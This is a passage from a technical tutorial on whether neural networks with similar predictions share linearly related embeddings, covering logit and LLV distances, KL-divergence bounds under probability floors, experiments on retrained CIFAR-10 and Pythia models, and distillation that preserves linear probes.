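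The number of label sets is another difficulty. With 7 labels and two dimensions, there are only 105 combinations of a pivot and a set, so Nielsen and colleagues computed d_rep from all of them. With 33 labels and ten dimensions, there are about 65 million sets for each pivot, so they used every pivot but only 250 random sets for each.

They argue that a sample is adequate as long as every label appears in it, which is very likely with so many draws. This is reasonable if the sets all give similar errors, but a rare set with a nearly singular L_J can have a very large error, and a small sample may miss it. Sampling also tends to overestimate σ_min, because the true minimum could belong to a set outside the sample. An upper bound calculated from a sample is therefore only an estimate.

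### Comparing the two distances

| | LLV distance | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Log-probabilities divided by their standard deviations | Centred logits |
| How it treats labels | Takes the worst one in the chosen set | Adds up all of them |
| Choices to make | Pivots, left-out label, inputs and λ | None |
| What it bounds | PLS-SVD dissimilarity | mCCA and d_rep |
| Main condition for the bound | Invertible matrices for all chosen labels and inputs | Variation in all m dimensions for mCCA, general position for d_rep |
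| Pentagon pair | 1 | 2.24ρ |

The logit distance is the better choice for most comparisons. It requires fewer decisions, and its theorem is about mCCA, a score that many researchers already use. LLV distances are easier to compare across pairs of models because a value such as 0.1 always means the same thing, while a logit distance of 1 can be large or small depending on the variance of the logits. But the LLV distance takes a maximum, so a single odd label can determine its value.

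Both distances need the log-probability of every label, so a service that returns only the few most likely tokens is not enough. Taking logits directly from the network is also safer than computing them from stored probabilities, because a very small probability may have been rounded to zero.

For the mCCA bound, the engineer would proceed as follows:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs, using many more inputs than there are dimensions, and centre the logits.
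2. If the networks differ in confidence, multiply the second network's logits by the constant that fits best.
3. Average the squared differences to get d_logit².
4. Calculate μ_m. For a language model with 50,000 tokens, the covariance matrix of the logits has 2.5 billion entries, but there is no need to build it. Its non-zero eigenvalues equal those of the m × m matrix ΣGGᵀ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the first network's embeddings and the columns of G are its centred unembeddings.
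5. Insert both numbers into the bound, and compare the result with the mCCA computed directly.

### The price of counting unlikely labels

Suppose two models with many labels agree on an input, except that the second gives one unlikely label twice the probability that the first does. If the first model gives that label a probability of 0.01, the KL divergence is about 0.003. If it gives the label a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is about 0.0000003. The logit distance is about 0.7 in both cases.

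This sensitivity makes the guarantees possible, but it also means the logit distance can pick up noise. A label with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million similar inputs, so the training data can hardly show whether its probability should be twice as high. Two networks may give it different scores simply because they started from different random weights.

These small differences add up over a large vocabulary. If the logits of 50,000 tokens each differ by 0.1, the logit distance is 22, even if none of those tokens is ever a plausible continuation.

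Nielsen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Preserving the structure of a model's representations, such as concepts that a linear probe can read, requires taking unlikely labels into account. But if those labels' scores have no meaningful structure, training a second model to match them may teach it noise.

A network can learn a label well even if that label is unlikely for a particular input. The label "ship" is improbable for a photograph of a cat, but the network has learned the unembedding of "ship" from many photographs of ships. The score for "ship" on the cat photograph therefore carries some information about where the photograph's embedding lies. But if a token almost never occurs in the training text, the network has little evidence from which to learn its unembedding.

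We can therefore leave out the rarest labels. If we keep only the 5,000 most common tokens of a language model and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, we get another softmax model with the same embeddings. The mCCA bound still applies to those embeddings, provided that the remaining unembeddings vary in all m dimensions. The logit distance and μ_m must both be computed from the reduced set. The bound can become tighter or looser, because removing labels reduces the variance of the logits as well as the noise.

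## Step five: decide whether a KL figure can still be used

Often the engineer will have only a KL divergence from someone else's report, or the two losses, rather than the logits of both networks. As step three showed, a small KL divergence alone guarantees nothing about the embeddings, but it does guarantee something if both models always give every label a probability of at least some positive number τ, called the probability floor.

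A difference in loss equals the KL divergence only if the first model generated the labels. *DV-Lens* (2026), a study of language-model parameters, shows that the difference otherwise also includes a term that depends on the actual labels. Suppose a set of blurry photographs is half cats and half dogs. One network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 for every photograph, and the other gives it 0.4. Their average losses are equal, but the KL divergence between them is 0.08.

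### Theorem 3.3

In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues prove two inequalities. The first, already used in step four, holds for any two models in the family:

d_logit² ≥ 2 · KL.

The second requires both models to keep every probability at or above τ, where τ is below 1/3:

d_logit² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL.

To prove the first, we fix an input and write δ for the difference between the two models' centred logits. The KL divergence is the gap between log Z and its tangent at the first model's logits, measured at the second model's logits. By Taylor's theorem, this gap is half the curvature of log Z in the direction δ at some point between the two. That curvature is the variance of δ's entries, weighted by the probabilities at that point. A variance is never larger than the sum of squares ‖δ‖², so the gap is at most ½‖δ‖².

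The constant 2 can be raised to 4, because the variance is at most half of ‖δ‖². *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves the equivalent fact that the softmax changes at most half as fast as its inputs. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) uses the same limit on curvature to study how well a small update to a transformer can reproduce a given attention pattern. With the constant 4, a KL divergence of 1 implies a logit distance of at least 2, but it does not imply that the embeddings differ, as step four showed.

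The proof of the second inequality also takes one input at a time.

1. **Rewrite the KL divergence.** Let r be the first model's probability for a label divided by the second model's. The KL divergence is the sum over labels of p′(y|x) · (r log r − r + 1). The added terms cancel because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. Every term is now zero or positive.
2. **Compare with the squared log-ratio.** All probabilities lie between τ and 1, so r lies between τ and 1/τ. On that range, (log r)² is at most 4(log τ)² times r log r − r + 1.
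3. **Put the weights back.** Each p′(y|x) is at least τ, so multiplying a term by p′(y|x)/τ can't make it smaller. The sum of the (log r)² is therefore at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence.
4. **Centre.** The logits are the log-probabilities minus their mean, and subtracting a mean never increases a sum of squares. Averaging over inputs completes the proof.

### Why a floor means bounded vectors

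If no embedding is longer than R and no unembedding is longer than S, every logit lies between −RS and RS, so every probability is at least exp(−2RS)/k.

Conversely, if a diverse model has embeddings of unlimited length, its label probabilities have no positive floor. Its shifted unembeddings span the space, so for an embedding in any direction, some pair of labels has different scores. The difference grows in proportion to the embedding's length, so the probability of the lower-scoring label shrinks exponentially towards zero. The unembeddings are always bounded because there are finitely many labels.

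On a finite set of test inputs, every softmax model has a positive floor, which is the smallest probability it assigns, so the practical question is how low that floor is.

### The numbers

Since k probabilities sum to 1, τ can be at most 1/k. This gives the best case for the theorem:

| Labels | Highest possible τ | Factor 4(log τ)²/τ | Limit on the logit distance if KL = 0.01 | KL that guarantees d_logit² ≤ 1 |
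|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 212 | 1.5 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 191,000 | 44 | 0.000005 |
| 50,000 | 0.00002 | 23 million | 484 | 0.00000004 |

Even these figures are too favourable, because a model with a floor of 1/k gives every label the same probability. With 50,000 tokens and a floor of half of 1/k, no token can get more than about 50%. To give one token 99%, a model must have a floor of about 0.0000002 or lower, which raises the factor to about 4.8 billion.

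The floor also limits the logit distance regardless of the KL divergence. All log-probabilities lie between log τ and 0, so d_logit² is at most k(log τ)². Theorem 3.3 gives a tighter bound only if the KL divergence is below kτ/4. For photograph a, the smallest probability in either network is 0.0049 and the KL divergence is 0.019. The floor alone limits the logit distance to 9.2, compared with 21 from the theorem, and the true distance is 0.75.

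### A tighter bound, and its limit

Steps 2 and 3 of the proof each assume a worst case, and the two cases can't occur together. Step 2 is tightest when r equals τ, which requires the second model to give the label a probability of 1. Step 3 is tightest when that probability is τ.

The curvature argument avoids this waste. Move in a straight line from the first model's logits to the second's. Each probability along the way is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, divided by a total that is at most 1, so it never falls below τ. The variance of δ's entries is then at least τ‖δ‖² at every point, by a lemma that Conangla Planes uses for the case of a single floor. The KL divergence is therefore at least ½τ‖δ‖², which gives

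d_logit² ≤ (2/τ) · KL.

For photograph a, the limit falls from 21 to 2.8. For 50,000 tokens, the factor in the best case falls from 23 million to 100,000:

| Labels | KL that guarantees d_logit² ≤ 1, if τ = 1/k | The same, if one label can get 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| 50,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |

The factor of 1/τ is unavoidable, as Nielsen and colleagues show with a two-label example. One model gives the labels probabilities 2τ and 1 − 2τ, and the other gives them τ and 1 − τ. When τ falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, the KL divergence falls from 0.00039 to 0.0000039, but the squared logit distance stays at 0.24. The KL divergence in the other direction is also proportional to τ, so using the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence would not remove the factor either.

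The pentagon networks from step three show the same effect. As ρ increases from 3 to 18, the KL divergence falls from 0.65 to 0.00016, but the smallest probability falls from 0.0035 to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The limit on d_logit² therefore rises from about 370 to about 4.4 × 10¹⁰.

With a large vocabulary, the squared logit distance d_logit² does not have to be as small as 1. For mCCA, it only has to be well below mμ_m, from step four. Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens and a floor of 0.0000002, and each token's logit has a standard deviation of 1 across inputs. The total variance is then 50,000. If the logits vary equally in all m directions, a KL divergence below 0.005 is enough for the improved bound on mCCA to exceed zero. If m is 768 and the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, the threshold is about 0.0007, and for 1/i² it is about 0.000004.

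Real language models are much further apart. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated a KL divergence of around 0.1 bits per byte between copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, trained from different random seeds. At four bytes per token, that is about 0.28 nats per token.

### When only one model has a floor

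Lemma E.4 of the 2026 paper covers the case where only the first model has a floor. For each input,

‖u(x) − u′(x)‖² ≤ (12 (log τ)² / τ) · KL + (9/τ²) · KL².

The squared term is necessary because the squared logit distance can grow like the square of the KL divergence. As the second model's probability for a label falls from τ towards zero, the logit distance and the KL divergence both grow in proportion to the logarithm of that probability.

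This bound doesn't carry over to averages, because a rare input can have a very large KL² without raising the average KL much. Conangla Planes gives an example where this happens even with a floor of 1/3. The first model gives three labels equal probability on every input. The second agrees with it except on one input in a million, where its logits are about 1,000 away from the first model's. The mean squared logit distance is 1, but the average KL divergence is at most 0.001.

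The floor also has to belong to the first model, whose probabilities weight the KL divergence. Suppose the second model gives a label a probability of 0.001 and the first gives it almost zero. As the first model's probability approaches zero, the KL divergence never rises above about 0.001, but the logit distance grows without limit. Nielsen and colleagues mention a student trained to imitate another model as a case where one model has a floor, but the usual training loss puts the student second, so one would have to compute the KL divergence in the other direction to use the lemma.

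### From KL to d_rep

Combining Theorem 3.3 with the bound on d_rep from step four gives Corollary 3.10. For two models in general position that both have the floor τ,

d_rep ≤ √(2m/(k − 1)) · (2 |log τ| / √τ) · √KL / σ_min.

For photograph a, this gives an upper bound of 30 on d_rep. Replacing the middle factor with √(2/τ) lowers the bound to 3.9, and the actual d_rep is 0.50. As in step four, a very small σ_min can make the bound useless, even when the floor is high.

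### What a KL figure says about likely labels

A KL divergence is more informative about labels that have a substantial probability. Conangla Planes proves a bound that requires a probability floor only for a chosen set of likely tokens, and only in the first model. Suppose ten tokens together have 99% of the first model's probability after some passage, and each has at least 2%. If the KL divergence for that passage is 0.001, the two models' logits for those ten tokens, centred among themselves, are at most 0.86 apart. But the bound still leaves most directions of the embedding unconstrained, as in step three, and the likely tokens change from passage to passage.

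### What to do in practice

The inequalities above are theorems, and the rest of this step is advice.

**Full logits are preferable when available.** With both models' logits, the engineer needs no bound from KL. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that one call to a language model produces logits for the whole vocabulary at every input position, but a commercial service may return log-probabilities for only some tokens. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) assigns the missing probability to a single "other" token. That is reasonable for estimating entropy, but merging tokens can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, and it hides the smallest probabilities.

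The floor, τ, is best read from the logits, because sampling won't find it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a sample of ordinary size can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. If a model's logits span 20 units on some input, its smallest probability is at most 2 × 10⁻⁹, so 2/τ is at least about a billion. *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (2025) plots GPT-2's output probabilities and finds that the smallest cluster at zero.

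**The smallest probabilities may not come from the model.** Evaluation code sometimes replaces very small probabilities with a fixed minimum. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a minimum of about 0.00000012 in one experiment before calculating KL divergences. Such a minimum gives no information about the model's logits. Numerical precision matters too. According to *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025), a small error in the logits can shift an unlikely token's log-probability by up to twice the error's size, but it hardly affects the log-probability of a token with a probability near 1.

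An average KL divergence can hide large differences between inputs, so it helps to look at the divergence input by input. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared Pythia models trained from different seeds. Over training, the models' predictions grew more alike where the next token was frequent, but ended further apart than they began where it was infrequent.

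**Label smoothing does not guarantee a floor.** Label smoothing trains a classifier towards slightly uncertain targets, for example 0.91 for the correct label and 0.01 for each of nine others. A network that matched these targets exactly would have a floor of 0.01, and 2/τ would be 200. But training only encourages the network to match them, and its probabilities may fall below 0.01 on a new input. Mixing the outputs with a uniform distribution enforces a floor, but the new log-probabilities are no longer dot products of embeddings and unembeddings, so the guarantees from step four don't apply to them.

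**If a guaranteed floor is essential, the lengths of the vectors can be limited.** This also limits how confident the model can be. With ten labels and RS = 2, the floor is at least 0.0018 and 2/τ is at most about 1,100, but no label can get a probability above 86%. Raising RS to 5 lets a label reach 99.96%, but lowers the guaranteed floor to 0.0000045 and raises the limit on 2/τ to about 440,000.

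## Check against evidence: what retrained networks show

Theorem 3.1 leaves open how often training produces two networks with nearly the same predictions but unrelated embeddings. Several groups have trained the same network more than once and found that the embeddings are usually clearly related, though seldom by an exact linear map.

### Ten classes around a circle

In a 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers whose embeddings had only two, three or five dimensions. A ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computed the embeddings, and a second network with three layers of 128 units computed the unembeddings. They trained ten classifiers for each embedding size, each from a different random seed, for 20,000 steps on batches of 32 images.

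The theory can apply to these networks because their embeddings are narrow. Ten classes are too few to meet the diversity condition at a width of 512, but they are enough for five dimensions or fewer. Two-dimensional embeddings are also easy to plot. Each class forms a cluster, and the clusters lie around the origin in some circular order.

One pair of two-dimensional networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mCCA of their embeddings was only 0.55. The truck cluster lies between automobile and ship in the first network, and between automobile and horse in the second. An invertible linear map of the plane can only preserve or reverse the clusters' circular order, so no such map turns one arrangement into the other. Since the two canonical correlations add up to 1.1, the best linear map explains between 30% and 51% of the variance of the whitened embeddings.

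The KL divergence between the distributions in this experiment was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other. Nielsen and colleagues describe this as close, but it is larger than any value in their simulation of the theorem. It is also nearly as large as the networks' losses. If every test image has one correct label, a network's loss equals the KL divergence from the true labels to its predictions, so the two networks were almost as far from each other as from the correct answers. For comparison, a network that gave all ten classes a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30.

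The pair shows that ordinary training can permute clusters as in the proof, and that two networks can have almost the same loss but quite different embeddings. It is not evidence for the theorem's limit or for Corollary 3.2, because these concern KL divergences and losses close to zero.

Nielsen and colleagues also plotted the difference in test loss against mCCA for pairs of networks with two, three and five dimensions. Some pairs with a small difference in loss had quite different embeddings, and some with a larger difference had more similar ones, so the engineer could not have identified the similar pairs by comparing losses.

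### How much the order varies

Ten clusters can lie around a circle in 181,440 different orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same. Only a small fraction of these orders appeared in the ten two-dimensional networks.

| Arrangement | Networks with it | Expected share if the order were random |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile next to truck | 10 of 10 | 22% |
| Cat next to dog | 10 of 10 | 22% |
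| Airplane next to bird | 5 of 10 | 22% |
| Only frog between airplane and bird | 4 of 10 | 3% |

If the orders were random, the chance of automobile being next to truck in all ten networks would be about one in three million. The positions of the airplane and bird clusters varied, but in nine of the ten networks the two were either neighbours or had only the frog cluster between them.

Nielsen and colleagues suggest that images from some classes are so similar that separating their clusters would hurt performance, while other clusters could go in several places equally well. The ambiguous photograph in step three supports this, because a network can hardly give both "automobile" and "truck" a high probability if another class lies between them. Few pictures could be taken for either a ship or a horse, so the data do little to fix the distance between those clusters.

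In nine or more dimensions, ten clusters can form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, with all clusters equally far apart. Permuting them then has no effect on mCCA, as with the triangle in step three. The order of the clusters matters only when there are more than m + 1 labels, because some classes then have to be closer together than others.

An ordinary ten-class classifier of width 512 has room for such a simplex, with all ten classes equally far apart, so permuting the clusters need not make its embeddings differ from those of a retrained copy. The embeddings can still differ along the 503 or more directions that do not affect the predictions. The smallest GPT-2, by contrast, has only 768 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens, so it cannot keep them all equally far apart, and two such models could give the same token different neighbours.

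### Wider networks are more alike

Nielsen and colleagues used artificial data to study the effect of width. They drew 20,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution and divided the plane into slices, like a cake. Each class consisted of one slice and the slice opposite. The networks had three layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units and a two-dimensional embedding. For each width and number of classes, they trained networks from twenty seeds and kept those with an accuracy above 90%:

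| Width of the layers | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks kept, 4 classes | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Networks kept, 6 classes | 16 | 17 | 19 | 19 | 20 |

As network width increased, the average LLV distance between networks and the average PLS-SVD dissimilarity of their representations both fell. Both measures also varied less from pair to pair. They fell together even where the LLV distance was too large for the bound in Theorem 4.7 to be informative.

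The accuracy filter probably did not create this trend. It removed more narrow networks than wide ones, and networks that fit the data badly are likely to be unusual in other ways, so keeping them would probably have made the narrow networks look less alike. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of width from the effect of fit. Wide networks passed the filter more often, so they may have been more similar because they came closer to the true labels.

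Roeder and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2020 with contrastive predictive coding. Their networks used 64-dimensional embeddings to match patches from the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 images. The correlation between two networks' embeddings rose during training, with more training data, and as the hidden layers widened from 64 to 8,192 units. They tested the effects of data and width on five pairs of networks per setting.

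In another experiment, Roeder and colleagues made sure that a perfect fit was possible. They first trained a network on 18 classes of points in the plane, then used its predictions as the correct answers for two new networks with the same architecture. After about 4,000 steps, a linear map aligned the new networks' two-dimensional embeddings almost perfectly. With real data, the network may be unable to express the true distribution.

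Their comparison of language models is harder to interpret. They ran about 2,000 sentences through the four sizes of GPT-2 and compared each pair of models with SVCCA, keeping between 16 and 768 directions. The last layers correlated more strongly than three earlier layers, as they expected from their theorem. However, the four models have different embedding widths, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. SVCCA scores can also be misleading, as step two showed.

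### How well do two Pythia models align?

A more direct test compares models of the same size. Nelson and colleagues took pairs of independently trained models with the same architecture, objective and data, and measured how well three kinds of map could match one model's representations to the other's. The most restrictive kind could only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. The second allowed a rotation or reflection and a change of overall scale, and the third allowed any linear map.

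The table gives the average distance between the mapped and actual vectors, divided by the largest distance between any two vectors. The masked autoencoders are image models that learn by filling in missing parts of a picture. One of their two pairs consists of models of different sizes. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Pair | Reordering | Rotation and scaling | Any linear map | Share of the improvement due to rotation and scaling |
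|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 78% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 55% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 67% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 85% |

The Pythia figures hardly justify Nelson and colleagues' claim that GPT-style models show "excellent linear alignment". For Pythia, the best linear map removes 40% of the error that remains after reordering, compared with about 80% for the masked autoencoders. The error left after this mapping is roughly three times as large for Pythia as for the autoencoders, although the linear identifiability theorem covers Pythia's last layer but not autoencoders. Of the four pairs, only the ResNets align less well than Pythia.

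It is also hard to say whether 0.131 is a small error, because the error is measured relative to the largest distance between two vectors, which depends on outliers. If the embeddings all lay about equally far from their mean, in unrelated directions, always guessing the mean would give an error of about 0.71. The linear map, with an error of 0.131, would then explain about 97% of the variance. But if a few very long vectors increased the largest distance until guessing the mean gave an error of 0.2, a map with the same error would explain only about 57%.

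Nelson and colleagues also fitted the maps without penalising large weights, and measured the error on the same inputs they used for fitting. This favours the more flexible maps, because with too few inputs a linear map can fit even unrelated vectors well (see step two).

This evidence is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an exact linear relation only when two models' distributions are equal. Kishino and colleagues' estimate in step five suggests that retrained Pythia models differ noticeably in their predictions, so we should expect some misalignment between their representations.

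The last column of the table shows that in all four pairs, a rotation and a change of scale achieve more than half of the improvement that an unrestricted linear map does. This result is more surprising, because the theorem would allow a matrix that stretches some directions a thousandfold. Training therefore seems to fix the relative sizes of different directions more firmly than the predictions require. The stable angles in Moschella and colleagues' autoencoders also suggest this.

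### Running the test on two networks

The engineer can avoid both problems with the Pythia figures by choosing a better baseline and testing on new inputs:

1. Run both networks on many more unlabelled pictures than there are embedding dimensions, and set half of the pictures aside.
2. On the other half, use least squares to find the matrix A and offset c that best predict the first network's embeddings as A f′(x) + c.
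3. On the pictures set aside, calculate the share of the variance in f(x) that this map explains. Guessing the mean scores about zero, so outliers can no longer make a poor fit look good.
4. Repeat the fit after shuffling the second network's pictures, to confirm that unrelated embeddings score no better than zero.
5. Move the probe. If its weight vector in the first network is w, its weight vector in the second is Aᵀw, and its threshold changes by w·c. Count its mistakes on labelled pictures.
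6. Train a fresh probe on the second network and compare.

Comparing the old probe with a fresh one helps locate a failure. If the fresh probe works and the old one does not, the second network still encodes the concept linearly, but the fitted map loses it. If both fail, as they would in the pentagon example, the second network probably doesn't encode the concept linearly.

A high score in step 3 does not guarantee that the probe will work, because the probe may read a direction with little variance. A map that explains 97% of the variance could still miss that direction completely.

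### Structure in the data

If a small KL divergence does not guarantee that embeddings agree, something else about training must explain why they often do, possibly the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a few hidden factors generate each input. The factors form a point z on a sphere. The points in each class cluster around their own centre v, with density proportional to exp(κ v·z), where κ sets how tightly they cluster. An unknown one-to-one function then turns z into the image or other input that the network receives.

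They prove that a classifier with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss has embeddings that are a linear function of z. In the simplest case, all classes are equally common, and the true probability of each class is proportional to exp(κ v·z). This is already a softmax model with z as the embedding, so a network of the right width can match the true distribution exactly. If two networks both match it, their distributions are equal, and by the linear identifiability theorem their embeddings are linearly related to each other as well as to z.

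Reizinger and colleagues tested this on simulated data by predicting the hidden factors from the learned embeddings with a linear map, using new samples. With 100 classes, the results were:

| Hidden factors | Shape of the clouds | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | As assumed, κ = 5 | 99.7% |
| 5 | As assumed, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 5 | As assumed, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| 10 | As assumed, κ = 10 | 97.2% |
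| 20 | As assumed, κ = 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | Normal distribution | 99.6% |
| 5 | Laplace distribution | 85.4% |

The drop at κ = 50 is relevant to Theorem 3.1. A larger κ means tighter clouds with less overlap, so fewer inputs are ambiguous and the best predictions are more confident. As with the pentagon networks, the loss then constrains the arrangement of the unlikely labels less. Reizinger and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained networks to tell individual samples apart, and suggested that different versions of the samples overlapped too much. That explanation fits less well here, where all samples of a class share a label.

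Their theorem assumes the lowest possible loss. Nielsen and colleagues object that Corollary 3.2 allows very different embeddings at losses only slightly above the minimum, so such a theorem may not be enough to explain what trained networks do. The simulations are partial evidence against this objection, since real training runs reached 99% or more in several settings. But the data in those runs followed the assumptions closely, and nobody knows whether photographs do.

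Reizinger and colleagues also tried more realistic images. They trained a ResNet-18 only to classify the object in each picture, then used a linear map to predict other properties from its embeddings. On Shapes 3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, the correlation between the object's predicted and actual size was 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a linear map applied directly to the pixels. On photographs of a robot arm, the object's position was harder to recover, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.71 for the two coordinates. In classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, linear probes could detect most of the properties marked by human annotators, although some, such as brightness, could also be detected in an untrained network.

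This is encouraging for the engineer, whose "indoors" concept is also not one of the network's labels. If both networks encode it linearly, a new probe trained on each will work. But Reizinger and colleagues compared each network with known factors, not with other networks, so their results do not show how well a probe trained on one network would transfer to another.

### The training objective

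Agreement at the last layer also depends on what the networks learn to predict. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes a 2021 study that compared image networks trained with and without labels. Their middle layers were very similar, but their final layers diverged because the networks trained with labels emphasised differences between classes.

The four GPT-2 models, by contrast, were most alike at the last layer. They all predict the next token from the same vocabulary, so identifiability theory gives a reason to expect their last layers to be similar. A network that classifies pictures and one that matches patches of pictures have different sets of possible outputs, so no theorem in this family relates their last layers, even if both fit their own data perfectly.

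### The course of training

Fehlauer and colleagues followed the KL divergence between retrained Pythia models through training, using five seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They found four phases:

- Until about step 16, the models give all tokens nearly equal probability, and the divergence hardly changes.
- Between steps 16 and 256, the models rapidly become more alike. They learn how common each token is but mostly ignore the context.
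- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they begin to use the context, and their predictions move apart.
- After that, they slowly become more alike again. The larger models do so faster, while the smallest finish about as far apart as they started.

Each model's loss fell throughout, even while the models were moving apart. Two models can therefore move apart while both get closer to the true distribution.

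The agreement around step 256 also shows why a small distance between two models' predicted distributions is not enough to establish that their representations are similar. If a model predicts the same token frequencies after every passage, its logits do not vary with the input. The eigenvalue μ_m in the mCCA bound is then zero, and the bound does not constrain the embeddings. Close predictions are informative about representations only when the models' logits vary with the context in m different directions.

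### Starting weights

Retrained networks may also agree because they began with the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They fine-tuned one language model to prefer a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. They checked whether the second model was more likely to name the animal than control models trained on numbers from an unaltered model.

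For Pythia-160M, the effect depended strongly on what the two models had in common:

| What the two models shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, as copies of one model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

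A preference can pass through unrelated numbers only if the two models connect numbers and animals in partly similar ways. The table therefore suggests that Pythia models keep some trace of their starting weights throughout pretraining. The preference sometimes passed between models that shared neither weights nor data order, so training on the same text must also create some common structure.

The pattern did not hold for OLMo, another family of models. 37% of runs beat every control when the models shared starting weights but not training text, and 48% did when they shared the text but not the weights. The measure is also indirect, because Tang and colleagues compared the models' behaviour, not their embeddings.

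This result affects how to interpret comparisons between Pythia models. Some of the retrained versions share their starting weights and some do not. Nelson and colleagues label their pair only as 0 and 1, so it is unclear which kind they compared. To measure how much agreement the data and objective produce by themselves, an engineer has to compare models that differ in both starting weights and data order.

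### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that agreement extends beyond retrained networks to models trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data such as images and text. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, these models converge on one shared representation of the world as they improve.

Some of the evidence above fits this idea. Wider networks have more similar representations, and the predictions of larger Pythia models converge faster late in training. Other evidence limits the idea. Fehlauer and colleagues found rare tokens to be an exception, and networks with different objectives diverged at their final layers.

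Reizinger and colleagues suggest that linear identifiability might explain the hypothesis. It could for two language models with the same vocabulary. But an image classifier and a language model have no labels in common, so their distributions can't be equal and the theorem doesn't apply. Explaining agreement between such models would require an assumption about the world, for example that the same hidden factors lie behind both pictures and text.

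The choice of measure matters even more. Huh and colleagues used a mutual nearest-neighbour score, which can disagree with mCCA in both directions. The wide and tall networks in step two had an mCCA of 1 but a neighbour score of 0. The pentagon networks can produce the opposite result. Suppose the photographs of each kind form a tight cluster instead of a single point, and the second network moves each cluster to its new place by rotating it about the origin. Each photograph keeps the same nearest neighbours, because they all belong to its cluster, so the neighbour score is 1 but the mCCA is still 0.

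A rising neighbour score could therefore mean only that models increasingly group the same inputs together. They might still arrange the groups differently, as the CIFAR-10 networks with permuted clusters do, and a linear probe that separates several groups from the rest in one model could then fail in another.

The same caution applies to pictures of a model's internal structure. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares small language models trained from four seeds, using a measure of how each token affects the model's components. The large-scale shapes looked very similar across seeds, with some differences in detail. But the pictures were made with UMAP, which mainly preserves which points are neighbours, and were compared by eye. Testing whether larger models also approach a linear relation would require reporting the neighbour score together with mCCA or the error of a linear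 map on new inputs, for the same pairs of models.

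## Apply it: distil a student that keeps its teacher's representation

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate the predictions of another, the teacher. Suppose the engineer's first classifier is too slow to run on a phone. The engineer could distil it into a smaller network and would like the "indoors" probe to keep working on that network. The engineer could only measure the distance between two finished networks, but in distillation can also choose which distance the training reduces.

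Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed the original method in 2015. The student minimises the sum of its cross-entropy on the true labels and the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and its own. So for photograph a, the student learns the correct label and also that the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.27.

People often judge a student by its accuracy alone. The position paper *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) questions the "retention assumption" that a student that matches the teacher's score has also kept the teacher's relevant abilities. Step three gives a reason to doubt this assumption for probes. If a probe reads information that affects only the scores of unlikely labels, the student can lose that information with almost no increase in KL divergence.

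### Linearly encoded concepts

A concept with C possible values, such as the colour of a bird's crest, assigns each input x a probability for each value. Nielsen and colleagues call a concept linearly encoded in f if each value c can be given a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c such that, for every x, the softmax of the scores w_c·f(x) + b_c equals those probabilities.

A softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a concept that is either true or false of each picture can't meet this definition. But the engineer can use the probabilities from the teacher's "indoors" probe as the concept, then measure how well a linear probe on the student can reproduce them.

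Theorem 4.3 of the 2026 paper answers this in terms of the logit distance from step four. Let the columns of G be the teacher's centred unembeddings and the columns of W the weight vectors w_c. If the teacher is diverse, its unembeddings span the space, so W = GH for some matrix H. The theorem states that

KL(concept ‖ best linear probe on the student) ≤ ½ ‖H‖² · d_logit²,

where the KL divergence is an average over inputs and ‖H‖ is the largest singular value of H. Several matrices H satisfy W = GH, and the one with the smallest norm gives the tightest bound.

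The proof has four steps:

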